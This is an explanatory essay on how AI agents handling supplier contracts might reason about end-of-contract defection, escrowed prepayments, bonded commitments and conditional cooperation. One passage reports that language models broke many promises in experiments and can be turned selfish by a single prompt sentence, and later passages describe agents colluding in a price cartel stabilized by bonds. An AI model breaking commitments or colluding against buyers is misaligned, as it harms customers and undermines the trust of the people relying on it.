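An agent can have a strong reason to wait before it stops paying a supplier, even when trust is low. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that the supplier is honest. If a dishonest supplier would default at once, paying in month 10 earns the buyer £14 on average, because the buyer gains £90 over three months from an honest supplier and loses £100 to a dishonest one. If a dishonest supplier would wait until month 12, the agent can collect a total of £60 in months 10 and 11 and then stop paying.

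But the supplier can reason about the agent too. If it learns that the agent never pays after month 9, then month 9 becomes the real end of the contract, and months 7 to 9 are at risk for the same reason that months 10 to 12 were. If the agent responds by stopping after month 6, months 4 to 6 are at risk, and two more cuts of three months would leave no contract.

Reducing the prepayments to £90, £60 and £30, with the rest in escrow, gives the agent the protection it hoped to get by stopping and keeps the trade going. The agent should put this schedule in the contract before month 1. If it demands new terms in month 10, the supplier may reasonably take this as a sign that the buyer is about to leave. Refusing to pay makes sense mainly when the supplier rejects every form of protection and the agent has good evidence of trouble, such as missed deliveries to other customers.

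### Whether to promise cooperation to the end

Suppose the supplier also uses an AI agent and must decide whether to commit it to delivering in month 12. By committing, the supplier gives up £70 it could have taken. In return, a buyer that believes the commitment can prepay for the whole year, which is worth £360 to the supplier, and has no need to protect itself by defecting first. Without the commitment, a buyer that reasons backward and has no other protection might not sign.

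The buyer has good reason to ignore a bare statement that the supplier's agent "always cooperates", because making it costs the supplier nothing. Language models have broken many of their promises in experiments, and a single sentence in the prompt can turn a cooperative model into a selfish one. The supplier could also replace its model in month 11. A £70 bond makes the commitment believable whatever model the supplier uses.

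Another objection is that a partner can exploit an agent that cooperates whatever happens. The agent's commitment should therefore depend on the buyer's conduct, as a conditional cooperator's does. An agent that has received the month 12 payment delivers the month 12 goods, but it need not supply a buyer that has stopped paying. It should also be able to stop delivering if the goods turn out to be dangerous. A principal might complain that its agent is passing up £70, but the principal accepted the buyer's money on the understanding that it would deliver.

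The strongest reason against a general rule of cooperating to the end is that partners may be cooperating against somebody else. Suppose two suppliers would charge £80 a month if they competed, but agree that both will bid £100 for every contract. Each cooperates by keeping to the agreement, and the buyer pays an extra £240 over twelve months. If one of them breaks the agreement in the last round of bidding and offers £90, it betrays its partner but saves the buyer £120. An agent that followed the general rule would have kept the price at £100.

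Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion of this kind. Two suppliers could each put down a bond that they lose if they undercut the other, and these bonds would stabilize their cartel just as the £70 bond stabilizes honest delivery. Giving buyers more freedom to choose suppliers they trust can carry a similar risk. Walker and colleagues note that quality improves when buyers don't have to accept the lowest bid, but that bidders may also find it easier to collude in such auctions.

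A principal can avoid much of this by committing its agent to specific obligations, such as delivering goods a customer has paid for, rather than to loyalty towards partners in general. The commitment then doesn't cover a price agreement with a competitor. Some cases remain difficult. When small buyers purchase jointly to get a better price, for example, their gain may come partly from efficiency and partly from the supplier's loss. The agent should refer such cases to its principal before it signs, because by the last round the other side may already have relied on its promise.
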